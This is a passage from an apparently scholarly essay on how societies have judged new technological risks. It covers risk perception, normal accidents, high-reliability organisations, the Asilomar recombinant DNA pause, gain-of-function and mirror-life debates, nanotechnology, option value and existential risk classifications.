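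Slovic called the first factor dread. A hazard scored high on it if people thought it uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal, unfairly distributed or dangerous to future generations. The second was unfamiliarity, which covered risks that are new, invisible, delayed or unknown to science. Nuclear reactor accidents scored high on both. Commercial aviation was somewhat dreaded but familiar, and household electrical appliances scored low on both. Microwave ovens were unfamiliar but not dreaded. The more people dreaded a hazard, the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it.

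Zeckhauser and Viscusi argue in *Risk within Reason* that society makes an expensive mistake by giving too much weight to unlikely but vivid dangers, and to new technologies whose risks are hard to estimate, while doing too little about the risks of cars and diet.

Yet much of what Slovic called dread corresponds to scale, irreversibility and external harm, and unfamiliar hazards are those that people cannot easily learn about by trial and error. In an earlier survey by his group, people thought nuclear power killed fewer people in an average year than anything else they were asked about, but many expected tens of thousands of deaths in a disastrous year. Their estimate of the yearly total was not wildly wrong, but like Teller, they were thinking about the worst single event.

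Dread is a much worse guide to probability. The people surveyed had no good way to judge how often a reactor core would melt, and the death toll from coal shows how harmful it can be to ignore the odds. Their ratings also may not have been independent, since someone who dislikes a technology may rate it badly on every scale. Widespread dread is a reason to check whether a catastrophe is possible, but researchers still have to estimate how likely it is.

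Slovic also defended strong reactions to small accidents. A train crash may kill many people but reveal little about trains, while a minor accident in a poorly understood system may be a sign of worse accidents to come. For technology B in the earlier example, ten years without an accident barely changed the odds between yearly accident rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. A single accident in those years would raise the probability of the higher rate from 50% to about 91%. If near misses are also ten times as common at the higher rate, a near miss, which kills no one, would be just as informative.

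### When to begin research

Slovic's surveys covered technologies that already existed. In *The social control of technology*, Collingridge (1980) examined how long a society can wait before acting on a new one. The Collingridge dilemma is that a technology becomes harder to control as people learn more about its effects, because by the time the harms are clear, companies have invested in it and users have arranged their lives around it.

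Collingridge's solution was for decision-makers to assume that they were ignorant and to prefer choices they could later reverse or correct, instead of relying on better prediction. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling find that scholars often cite the dilemma but rarely engage with the rest of his argument.

The dilemma favours starting safety research as early as possible only if early research can find flaws. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new technology has a hidden flaw. Correcting it would cost $10 million in year 5 but $1 billion in year 15, when it would come to light anyway. Research certain to find the flaw by year 5 would save $99 million on average (10% of $990 million), without counting the harm prevented. If the research had only one chance in ten of finding the flaw by then, the average saving would be $9.9 million, and a programme costing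 $2 million a year for five years would cost about as much as it saved.

The chance of controlling a technology early varies widely between technologies. Collingridge drew mainly on nuclear power, pollution and the car. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the legal scholar Edward Parson finds from later experience that Collingridge's dilemma is less severe in some cases. If a new product may cause harm in a familiar way, such as by releasing a known pollutant, chemists can study that pollutant before anyone knows how the product will sell. Lead was already a known poison in 1922, so General Motors could have investigated the exhaust from leaded petrol before selling the fuel.

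Parson also thinks societies can manage a poorly understood risk if it is easy to control. For example, a country has few nuclear plants, technically skilled organisations run them, and almost everyone agrees they need strict precautions. Engineers can therefore add several layers of protection without knowing exactly which accident to expect.

Harms that work in a previously unknown way are harder to anticipate. Before chemists could warn about CFCs, they had to discover how the gases did their damage, and by then CFCs were in use around the world. Parson sees particular difficulty with technologies whose effects depend on how people respond to them, and with loosely defined ones, among which he includes nanotechnology and artificial intelligence. Researchers who start early on such a technology may study a version that nobody ends up using.

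Collingridge's own remedy suggests that researchers can do useful work even when they don't know the specific harm. They can identify what would make a technology hard to abandon, and keep alternatives available. In the 1920s, for example, work on ethanol as a fuel additive would have made it easier to give up lead, however dangerous lead turned out to be.

### Perrow's normal accidents

Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984) attributed the danger to how a system's parts affect one another. He developed the theory after the Three Mile Island accident, in which four failures combined, each manageable on its own. He used the term "system accident" for several failures, perhaps all small, that interact in a way neither designers nor operators anticipated.

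Perrow sorted systems by two properties. Interactions are complex when parts share connections, feed back into one another or serve several purposes, so that a fault in one place can have surprising effects elsewhere. They are linear when one step follows another in a visible order. Coupling is tight when operators can't delay a process, change its order or find a substitute for a missing part. It is loose when there is time and slack to recover. In Perrow's encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal*, the chart includes these systems:

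| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, the post office | Universities, research firms |

If a dam wall cracks, engineers can understand what is happening but may be unable to stop it. A university is full of unexpected interactions, but another lecturer can fill in for one who is ill, and a dean can reverse a bad decision. A chemical plant may use waste heat from a late stage to warm an earlier one, so a fault in the later stage can disrupt the earlier one, and operators may have little time to work out why.

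Managers of complex, tightly coupled systems also face contradictory demands. Tight coupling requires quick orders from the top, where someone can see the whole system, but complexity requires judgment by the people closest to the fault. Adding safety devices can make matters worse. In 1966, a piece of zirconium fitted to the Fermi reactor in Michigan as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

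Perrow concluded that accidents in complex, tightly coupled systems are "normal", meaning unavoidable even if rare. Where an accident could kill hundreds of people or contaminate a large area, he recommended abandoning the technology, shrinking it, or redesigning it to be simpler and less tightly coupled. This supports a dedicated research field only if researchers can find a safer design. Otherwise, Perrow's advice is to stop using the technology, and more research would only delay that.

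Perrow's theory does not explain many of the worst disasters. He said that Chernobyl, the loss of the *Challenger* space shuttle, the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill and the chemical leak at Bhopal in India, which killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people, were not true system accidents. He blamed large, avoidable mistakes by designers, managers and workers. He also thought Bhopal showed that a catastrophe needs an unlucky combination of circumstances, such as the wrong wind direction and a crowd of unprotected people nearby. The US government counted 17 American chemical releases in 20 years that could have been as deadly as Bhopal if the other conditions had been present.

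He wrongly predicted that the growth of air travel would guarantee "catastrophic accidents on a monthly basis". There was only one fatal airline accident in 2023.

### High-reliability organisations

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers answered Perrow by studying organisations that run dangerous operations with few disasters, including American air traffic control and two aircraft carriers. They found skilled staff, stable technical processes, constant attention to small failures, and leaders who made safety a high priority. In an emergency, authority passed to whoever knew most about the problem. This may avoid the conflict Perrow saw between central orders and local judgment.

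Roberts proposed calling an organisation highly reliable if it had avoided catastrophic failure on tens of thousands of occasions when it could have occurred. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, object that almost any organisation still operating would meet this standard. At 2025 traffic levels, the world's airlines could have a fatal crash every day and still complete more than 100,000 safe flights per crash.

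They also doubt that these organisations provide a test of Perrow's theory. Air traffic control works well partly because its designers loosened the coupling, dividing the sky into sectors and keeping aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct mistakes. The carriers were operating in peacetime, when officers could postpone a landing in bad weather. La Porte and his colleague Paula Consolini wrote that people in these organisations knew almost everything technical about what they were doing. The makers of a new technology lack such knowledge, so it's unclear how far they could copy these methods.

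Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, criticize Perrow for defining complexity and coupling vaguely and for giving a whole industry one position on his chart, although its plants may have very different designs. Aircraft are in the dangerous corner of the chart although they rarely crash, and mining is in a safer part although it has killed many workers. Perrow admitted in a footnote that he might have placed some systems partly according to how often they failed. If so, their accident records can't also confirm his theory.

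The comparison of accident rates is slightly unfair to Perrow, because his theory concerns only system accidents and most mining deaths come from ordinary failures of single parts. A proper test would measure complexity and coupling first, then count system accidents separately. Wolf and Berniker attempted something close to this in the petroleum industry in 1999, and Perrow cites their results as support. Their study suggests that researchers can measure complexity and coupling within one industry, where plants face similar hazards, but comparing a refinery with a university is much harder.

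Leveson and colleagues accept that complexity and tight coupling make accidents more likely, but not that either is unavoidable in a given industry. Engineers choose how much of each to build in, usually trading safety against efficiency. They can remove a hazard, simplify a process or separate its parts instead of adding another backup. On this view, research on safer designs is worth funding even for Perrow's most dangerous systems.

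### Sagan's test on nuclear weapons

By 1993 the United States had kept nuclear weapons for almost half a century without an accidental nuclear explosion, which seemed to support high-reliability theory. The political scientist Scott Sagan collected accidents and near misses involving the American arsenal and asked which theory explained them better. His book *The Limits of Safety* describes a disturbed pilot who deliberately turned on both arming switches for his aircraft's nuclear bombs. The book also describes false warnings during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 that led radar operators and pilots to believe the country was under attack.

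In another of his cases, retold in Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010), an Atlas missile was ready for a test launch at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California when the crisis began. The Air Force put nuclear warheads on other missiles at the base but still launched the Atlas as planned. Soviet observers could have mistaken the launch for the start of a war.

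Sagan had expected high-reliability theory to explain nuclear weapons safety well, but concluded that Perrow's theory fitted the evidence better. He added a political explanation, that military units sometimes hid their mistakes or drew the wrong lessons from them because they had their own interests to protect. Reporting systems that limit punishment help to overcome this problem in aviation, but secrecy makes them harder to run for nuclear weapons.

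Leveson and colleagues point out that the same near misses can be read as proof of luck or of robust defences. The absence of an accidental nuclear explosion can't settle this, because by the 3/*n* rule, 81 years without one (1945 to 2026) rule out only rates above about one in 27 years. It is more useful to ask what kept each near miss from becoming an accident. A planned safeguard would support the optimists, while one person happening to show good sense would support Sagan. Sagan's cases give good reason to doubt an organisation's account of its own safety, and to want outsiders to have access to its records.

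### Wildavsky's case for trial and error

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought that trying to prevent every accident was itself dangerous. Soon after the accident at Three Mile Island, in the letter *Trial Without Error* (1979), he argued that the steam engine would never have survived a demand for guarantees against error. Early models are unreliable, but people improve them through use. If people have to prove a technology is safe before trying it, they run fewer trials, find fewer mistakes and keep older technologies that may be worse.

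Aaron Wildavsky's *Searching for Safety* (1988) describes a choice between anticipation, or preventing harm, and resilience, or recovering from harm and learning from it. Anticipation requires people to know what will go wrong, how likely it is and how to stop it without causing something worse. Resilience requires resources that are useful in many emergencies, such as money, knowledge and communications. If a society uses those resources to guard against imagined dangers, it has less left to respond to real ones.

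Wildavsky also believed that wealth itself makes people safer. *Risk and Safety*, by Wildavsky and Wildavsky, cites an estimate that a 15% rise in income improves a 45-year-old factory worker's safety as much as removing every hazard from his workplace. Estimates like this can overstate the effect of money, because poor health also lowers people's incomes.

The sociologist James Short (1990), in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, agreed with Wildavsky that some risks are worth taking to improve later safety, but found him too confident. Companies do not always learn from mistakes if hiding them is cheaper. The people harmed by a trial may not be those who benefit from its lessons. Scientists also discover many hazards through research and monitoring, not just through product use. Short thought that basic science might add more to safety than the practical experience Wildavsky preferred.

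Wildavsky's argument fails when a single error could do more harm than society can recover from. It also fails when errors stay hidden until it is too late to correct them, as happened with asbestos. His approach therefore suits technology A but not technology B. B may still be worth using for its other benefits, but learning from experience can't justify using it.

He knew about the first exception. In *The Prophylactic Presidency* (1978), he and Sanford Weiner wrote that a society must anticipate difficulties from which it could not recover. Yet his 1988 book generally favoured anticipation only when people could predict a danger well and knew what to do about it. The two rules conflict when a danger is both unrecoverable and poorly understood, because waiting for experience could be fatal but nobody knows enough to prevent the harm reliably.

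Research before the first accident is one way to gain that knowledge, but Wildavsky saw a difficulty with this too. If experience is unsafe, he wrote in 1979, only theory is left, and theorists can imagine far more disasters than will ever happen. He suggested guarding against only the most likely or most dangerous ones. For a technology nobody has used, identifying those would also depend on theory.

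## Biotechnology and nanotechnology, 1973 to today

By 1973 molecular biologists could cut a piece of DNA out of one species and join it to the DNA of another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some of its inventors asked for a pause, although it had harmed nobody and biologists could judge its dangers only from theory.

### The pause and the conference

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut, but dropped the experiment after colleagues objected. At a 1973 meeting, scientists learned that joining DNA had become much easier and voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to examine the risks. The Academy returned the question to the biologists by choosing Berg to head its committee, as Time's *Doomsday* recounts. Other laboratories were already asking for the new materials,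 some for the kind of tumour-virus experiment Berg had dropped.

In July 1974 Berg and the other committee members published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to put off experiments that might give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and experiments with genes from tumour viruses. They admitted that they were judging a potential danger from little data. As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied.

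About 150 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide how work could resume. They agreed that the strength of the containment should match the estimated risk of the experiment (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975, *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*). Nobody had measured those risks, so the biologists ranked experiments by how plausible harm seemed. DNA from a monkey, for example, ranked above DNA from a frog because it was more likely to carry a virus that could infect people. They postponed the riskiest experiments.

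Containment was both physical, ranging from ordinary good practice to sealed laboratories, and biological, using bacteria so weakened that they would die outside the laboratory. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of the research, turned this approach into guidelines in June 1976. For one class of experiments, the guidelines allowed no more than one bacterium in 100 million to survive an escape. A spill of 10 billion could still leave about 100 alive, so safety also depended on the survivors being unable to compete with wild bacteria.

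The evidence soon favoured relaxing the rules. Specialists who met in 1977 concluded that biologists were very unlikely to turn the standard laboratory strain into an epidemic one by accident. NIH scientists then tested one of the original fears in a maximum-security laboratory. They put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria, exposed mice to the bacteria, and found them far less infectious than the virus. The NIH loosened the guidelines from January 1979, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most experiments.

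### False alarm or success?

Researchers have since done millions of these experiments without a documented outbreak of disease, and diabetics have used insulin from engineered bacteria since 1982. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, soon regretted it and campaigned against the rules that followed. In a 1977 television interview quoted in Distillations, Berg said that raising the alarm had been right at the time but that he didn't know what he would do if he had to repeat it. By then the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, had stopped some of the work at Harvard for several months, and Congress was considering laws. Hardy writes in *Decoding the Great Recombinant DNA Debate* that many of the scientists involved remember the dispute as one of the most bitter controversies in modern science.

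Some of these judgements softened over time. In *The recombinant DNA controversy*, Berg and Singer (1995) described the conference as the start of an exceptional era for science and for public discussion of science policy. Neither was neutral, since both had helped to organise Asilomar and Singer had co-chaired the 1973 meeting.

The pause was defensible even though the biologists overestimated the danger. If a sensible observer in 1974 saw one chance in 1,000 of an outbreak that would kill 100,000 people, the expected loss was 100 lives. Waiting seven months in a field that had barely begun did little harm by comparison. The strict rules are harder to defend, because they slowed useful research for two and a half years. But the NIH could undo them, and did once it had evidence. Collingridge later recommended making decisions that can be corrected in this way.

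Recombinant DNA is also a case against building a research field too quickly. A few studies answered the main question within five years. The lasting result was mostly oversight, including the local biosafety committees that still review recombinant DNA experiments. No large community of scientists went on studying the dangers of the technology as such.

### Why biological safety became a lasting field

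The wider field of biological safety has older roots. Safety staff from American military laboratories began holding yearly conferences in the 1950s, and in 1984 they and their civilian colleagues founded a professional association. The microbiologist Robert Pike and his colleague S. Edward Sulkin collected 4,079 cases of laboratory-acquired infection from between 1930 and 1978, 168 of them fatal. Fewer than a fifth followed an accident that anyone had noticed, so investigating spills and broken glass was not enough, and researchers also had to measure how germs move through the air of a room.

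Infected staff pose the same kind of problem as technology A, because people can count the cases and correct their causes. But germs, unlike boilers and cars, copy themselves. Two releases in the late 1970s show the difference this can make.

Asilomar's organisers left weapons off the agenda, and at about the same time the Soviet Union was secretly expanding its germ-weapons programme. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed tainted meat, and President Yeltsin did not admit that the military was responsible until 1992. This secrecy kept other laboratories from learning anything useful from the accident for 13 years. A team led by the biologist Matthew Meselson then mapped where 77 patients had been and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

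Anthrax rarely spreads from person to person, so the deaths stopped. If each of those 77 patients had infected two people, and each new patient had infected two more, the tenth round alone would have added almost 79,000 cases (77 × 2¹⁰).

A strain of influenza that had disappeared in the 1950s reappeared in China and the Soviet Union in 1977 and spread. It was so similar genetically to samples from about 1950 that it can't have been evolving in people or animals in the meantime, and it had probably been in a freezer. Some scientists suspect a laboratory accident, while others think a vaccine trial with a poorly weakened virus is more likely. The American swine flu scare of 1976 may have prompted researchers to take out old strains for vaccine work. The disease was fairly mild, and people over about 25 were largely immune, but nobody could recall the virus once it had spread, and its descendants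 circulated until 2009.

Several of the six reasons for a dedicated safety field apply to these releases. The harm is external and can be irreversible, and its size depends far more on the organism than on the size of the mistake. Researchers can learn to prevent needle injuries by trial and error, but they can't learn to prevent pandemics that way.

### The dispute over more transmissible viruses

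In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin made versions of bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The natural virus had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it but rarely spread from person to person. An American advisory board asked journals to withhold details of the work, then changed its mind after seeing revised papers, and both papers appeared in 2012.

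Supporters of such "gain-of-function" work argued that it helps health officials prepare vaccines and know which changes in wild viruses to watch for. Opponents said that safer experiments could answer most of the same questions, and that a single infected worker might start a pandemic. In 2014 Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated this risk from the recorded infection rate in American high-security laboratories, about two infections per 1,000 laboratory-years. They multiplied this rate by a 5% to 60% chance that one infection would start a wide epidemic, which gives roughly one pandemic per 1,000 to 10,000 laboratory-years. Since a pandemic of this virus might kill many millions, they estimated between 2,000 and 1.4 million expected deaths for each year that one laboratory did the work.

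Fouchier replied that the average record of other laboratories was irrelevant to his own, which had extra barriers and vaccinated staff. After adjusting for each precaution in turn, he estimated that such a pandemic would occur far less than once in 33 billion years. Like General Electric in its estimate for reactor shutdowns, he assumed that nothing could defeat several safeguards at once. Lipsitch and Inglesby relied instead on recorded infections, but these were only a handful and involved other germs.

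Imperiale and Casadevall, microbiologists and founding members of the advisory board, complain in *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma* (2026) that people use "gain of function" for harmless routine experiments as well as dangerous ones. They attribute the long deadlock to differences over values, which more discussion may not settle. But two estimates this far apart can't differ only because of values. Better records of laboratory accidents would narrow the gap, and biology has long lacked a confidential reporting system like the one NASA runs for aviation.

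American policy has changed several times. In 2014, after several accidents in federal laboratories, the government stopped funding work expected to make influenza viruses, or the coronaviruses that cause the lung diseases SARS and MERS, more dangerous. In 2017 it replaced the ban with case-by-case review, which covered only a few projects. The debate intensified after 2020, when people began to ask whether COVID-19 had come from a laboratory, a question that is still open. The Biden administration wrote a broader policy that was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an order that halted federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research until the White House science office wrote a stricter policy. The office missed its 120-day deadline.

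In April 2026 two senators introduced the *Engineering Biology Readiness Act* (2026), which would require an analysis of the risks of engineered biology but would not set rules for transmissible viruses. Britain has put more of its effort into preparedness. The government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026) report lists more than £1.83 billion for a network of national biosecurity centres, and warns that new tools are speeding up gain-of-function experiments and making risky work possible for more people. Researchers have begun trials to measure how much AI systems help laboratory novices.

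### Mirror life

The latest warning concerns hypothetical organisms called mirror bacteria. Many of life's molecules could come in two forms that are mirror images, like a pair of hands. All known life builds its DNA from "right-handed" units and its proteins almost entirely from "left-handed" ones. A mirror bacterium would be an ordinary bacterium with every such molecule reversed. Evolution can't produce one from existing life, because all the molecules would have to reverse at once, but scientists might be able to make one in a laboratory.

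In 2019, building mirror bacteria looked like an exciting project. Ornes's *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* describes a four-day meeting that February at which some 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists chose mirror bacteria as a strong candidate for National Science Foundation funding. The foundation awarded two grants totaling nearly $4 million, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). Also in 2019, Open Philanthropy began to fund the biologist Kevin Esvelt's work on biosecurity, including whether mirror life was a cause for concern, Ornes reports.

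In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had wanted to make mirror bacteria themselves, published *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024). They write that most of them had begun as sceptics. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules. Experiments with single mirror proteins show that the body struggles to cut them up, a step it needs for a full immune response. The scientists argue that a mirror bacterium that got in through a small cut might therefore multiply unchecked, and that the same could be true in animals and plants. Outside the body, the viruses that kill bacteria could not infect it, and many of the microbes that eat bacteria might leave it alone. It would find less food than ordinary bacteria, but some nutrients have no handedness, and it could use those as well as they do.

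Adamala and colleagues judged the harm from mirror bacteria irreversible because no remedy could reach far enough. Doctors might treat some patients with mirror antibiotics, and breeders might produce resistant crops, but nobody could treat every soil and ocean, where the bacteria would also keep evolving. They didn't trust containment either, because laboratories have accidents and a built-in weakness could disappear through evolution or be removed by somebody. Biologists at Asilomar could start with strong containment and relax it as they gained experience, but the first failure with mirror bacteria might leave no chance to correct it. Adamala and colleagues therefore recommended that nobody make the bacteria unless compelling evidence shows them to be safe. They wanted research on individual mirror molecules, which may make longer-lasting drugs, to continue freely.

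Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist who works on synthetic organisms, disagreed. He told Scientific American, in *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, that mirror bacteria would be at a gross competitive disadvantage and would survive poorly, and he doubted the value of raising an alarm so far ahead of the technology. Imperiale and Casadevall agree with the ban but point out that the immune system can respond to some mirror-form molecules. The anthrax bacterium has a coat made of a mirror-form building block, and a vaccine based on that coat produced useful antibodies. They also wonder whether mirror microbes already live somewhere on Earth, unnoticed because they won't grow in ordinary cultures. There is no evidence that such microbes exist, but if they do, other life evidently copes with them.

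The two sides differ mainly on how well a mirror bacterium would compete for food, and there is little evidence on this. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) summarises a September 2025 workshop where speakers held a wide range of views on the threat, and one thought it premature to choose measures against it. They still found some common ground, and Ellington himself suggested that a mirror ribosome, the machine that makes a cell's proteins, might be a sensible red line.

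Safety researchers can study the risk from mirror bacteria without building them. *Microbial Primer* suggests testing whether ordinary bacteria can grow on mirror nutrients, because a mirror bacterium would face the equivalent problem among ordinary nutrients. Starvation would support Ellington's view, while healthy growth would support the warning. Other scientists are working out how to detect mirror organisms, and *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for 'mirror life' bio-hazards* proposes one method that uses light.

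The decisions on mirror life so far are mostly declarations, and none of them binds laboratories. Think Global Health reports that researchers, funders and policymakers signed an appeal against creating mirror life, though contributors to the same piece argue that self-restraint is not enough. In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board called for international guardrails well before mirror life becomes possible. RAND, a research organisation, proposes in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* that the United States begin by engaging China, because a release by anyone could harm everyone. At a Geneva meeting reported in GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), the adviser Gérard Escher preferred a few narrow red lines to a sweeping global framework. The UK government promised only to work with experts to understand mirror biology, which it classed as a medium-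 to longer-term matter.

Ireland (2026) reports in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that no group is known to be trying to make a mirror organism now, and that experts estimate it would take another 10 to 30 years of work. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) warns that a determined effort could be quicker. It also contrasts mirror life with nuclear weapons, which were already in use when experts warned about them.

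Mirror life is about as strong a case for early research as this history offers. The possible harm is enormous, the research is inexpensive, and waiting sacrifices few benefits because chemists can make mirror molecules in other ways. The case for a large permanent field is weaker. If the feeding experiments and immune studies are reassuring, much of the reason for such a field disappears. If they are not, the main task is to enforce a ban.

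### Nanotechnology and the grey goo

Nanotechnologists work with matter at the scale of billionths of a metre. K. Eric Drexler, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made the idea famous with *Engines of Creation* (1986). He imagined "assemblers", machines the size of large molecules that would build things atom by atom, including copies of themselves. If each machine copied itself in 1,000 seconds, the population would double 36 times in ten hours, reaching about 69 billion. In less than two days the machines would outweigh the Earth, though they would run out of raw material long before then. People called the worst case "grey goo", in which tough replicators escape, feed on living things and outcompete them.

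Drexler wanted safety work to begin before anyone could build an assembler, and in 1986 he and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute to encourage it. In 2000 the institute published guidelines against designing machines that could replicate in an uncontrolled environment. That year Bill Joy, chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired*. Joy feared self-copying products of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics because individuals, not only states, might one day make them. He wanted scientists to give up the most dangerous lines of research.

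The chemist Richard Smalley, who had won a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, replied that assemblers could not work. He argued that to place one atom, a machine would have to control the atoms around it, and its "fingers" would be too fat and too sticky. Drexler answered that his designs had no such fingers, and that living cells already contain molecular machines that build other molecules. Smalley thought this proved little, since enzymes work in water and make only certain kinds of material. Neither could point to an experiment that settled the dispute.

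Governments were by then spending heavily on a different kind of nanotechnology, mainly new materials, coatings and electronics. The British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study the risks. In their 2004 report, the two academies found no evidence that anyone would build self-replicating machines in the foreseeable future. They focused instead on tiny manufactured particles, which can be more toxic than larger particles of the same substance and may reach parts of the body that larger ones cannot. They recommended a dedicated research centre, which the government declined to fund.

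Drexler changed his emphasis too. In a 2004 paper, he and Chris Phoenix argued that factories could make things atom by atom without any free-living replicator, so creating grey goo would take a deliberate and difficult project. Drexler said he wished he had never used the term "grey goo".

The US government's nanotechnology programme spent about $35 million on health and environmental safety research in 2005, some 3% of its budget, and around $100 million a year by 2012. Toxicologists started a journal, *Nanotoxicology*, in 2007. In 2008 a British team reported that long carbon nanotubes injected into mice caused inflammation and scarring like that from asbestos, while short or tangled ones did not. In 2013 the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health recommended a very low limit on nanotubes in workplace air. Regulators had this warning while the industry was still small,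 whereas they had acted on asbestos only after decades of worker deaths.

Nanotechnology safety research therefore continued without its founding forecast by changing its subject from runaway machines to the toxicity of particles. Most of the new researchers had trained on air pollution and mineral fibres and drew little on Drexler's theory. Their results are useful, but they are not evidence that he was right to found a movement against runaway machines. Fear of those machines may only have helped to get the first committees appointed. The forecast has not been refuted either. Particle toxicology could not determine what Drexler's proposed manufacturing systems would be able to do. In 2006, a National Research Council panel requested by Congress reported that nobody could yet predict this reliably, and it recommended experiments to find out.

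## Irreversible and global catastrophe as a reason, since 1974

Mirror bacteria and runaway nanomachines alarmed people mainly because nobody could recall them once they had spread. Economists had already found a way to value such permanence. In 1974, Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in a separate paper, studied decisions such as whether to build on wild land. A government that preserves a valley can still develop it later, but development permanently destroys the wilderness.

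### The value of waiting

The same reasoning applies to a new technology. Suppose deploying it brings a benefit of 10 now. Later it will bring either another benefit of 10 or a harm of 25, both equally likely, and researchers can find out which before then.

If nobody can withdraw the technology, deploying it now is worth 2.5, the first 10 minus an average later loss of 7.5. Waiting for the research is worth 5, because society gives up the first 10 but has a 50% chance of gaining a later 10 if it deploys only when the results are good. If society could withdraw the technology once it knew the answer, deploying now would be worth 15, because society would gain the first 10 and still have a 50% chance of another 10.

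| | Deploy now | Wait |
|---|---:|---:|
| Irreversible, research gives the answer | 2.5 | 5 |
| Irreversible, no answer comes | 2.5 | 0 |
| Reversible, research gives the answer | 15 | 5 |

If no answer comes, deploying later would still mean an average loss of 7.5, so a government that waited would never deploy and would gain nothing. The prospect of an answer raises the value of waiting from 0 to 5. Economists call this difference option value, or quasi-option value. The OECD lists uncertainty, irreversibility and the opportunity to learn more as its three conditions. Option value doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, as Fisher (1997) notes in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*.

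An irreversible action can still be the right one, as Fisher and Hanemann (1985) stress in *Quasi-Option Value*. In the example, waiting for the research is worthwhile only if the research costs less than 2.5. If deploying now brought 13 at first instead of 10, it would be worth 5.5, which is more than waiting would be worth even if the research were free.

They also distinguish what people can learn by research from what they can learn only by going ahead. Biologists can study a forest's medicinal plants without cutting it down, but an oil company may have to drill to find out whether there is oil. If people can learn only by using a technology, waiting achieves nothing and a small trial may be best. Deploying a tenth of the technology now would bring 1, followed by either 10 from full deployment or a loss of 2.5. That averages 4.75, nearly as good as waiting for research. Wildavsky's case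 for trial and error depends on trials like this one. The calculation doesn't hold for anything that copies itself, such as a mirror bacterium, because a small release could do as much damage as a large one.

### Losses with no known limit

The example assumes that the worst loss is 25. The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman asked what happens to a cost-benefit analysis when nobody can set such a limit. His main case was climate change. Records contain few extreme events, so analysts are unsure both of the odds and of how quickly they fall as the losses grow. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) argued that this uncertainty produces a "fat tail", in which extreme losses remain likely enough to dominate the total expected loss.

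Suppose a loss of $1 billion has a yearly chance of 1 in 10, a loss of $10 billion a chance of 1 in 100, and so on, with each tenfold larger loss ten times rarer. Each step then adds $100 million to the expected yearly loss, so the total is infinite if the steps continue forever. If each tenfold larger loss were instead a hundred times rarer, the steps would add $100 million, $10 million, $1 million and so on, for a total of about $111 million, but we can't tell from ordinary years which pattern is right.

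In Weitzman's model the problem is worse, because the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as people approach destitution. Under certain conditions, the expected loss is infinite and cost-benefit analysis no longer works, a result he called the dismal theorem.

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that Weitzman had made an important point about choosing probability distributions, but that the theorem holds only with both a fat tail and unlimited exposure to loss. If the world in the example could lose at most $100 trillion, there would be six steps and the expected loss would be $600 million a year. Weitzman (2011) wrote that he cared far more about the basic ideas than about the form he had given them.

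Nordhaus's reply makes the expected loss finite, but the loss is still sensitive to extreme events. In the capped example, half of it comes from events that cost $1 trillion or more, the largest of which has a chance of 1 in a million a year. Research that set a lower ceiling on the damage could change the estimate of expected loss more than decades of records of ordinary accidents could.

### Bostrom's grid and urn

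In a 2002 paper, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified risks by scope (personal, local or global) and severity (endurable or terminal), without putting a price on them. Among personal risks, a stolen car is endurable and a fatal car crash is terminal. Among local risks, a recession in one country is endurable and a genocide is terminal. The thinning of the ozone layer was global but endurable.

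Bostrom called risks that are both global and terminal "existential". *Agential Risks* (Torres, 2016) summarises his definition as including both human extinction and a permanent, severe fall in the quality of life. In 2013 Bostrom extended the grid's scope to future generations and added a severity level for harms too small to notice.

Bostrom also argued in 2002 that trial and error can't work for existential risks, because nobody would be left to learn from the error. This goes further than Teller's argument about reactors, since the world could still learn from Chernobyl. The grid doesn't measure probability, however, so grey goo belongs in its worst corner whether or not anyone could ever make it.

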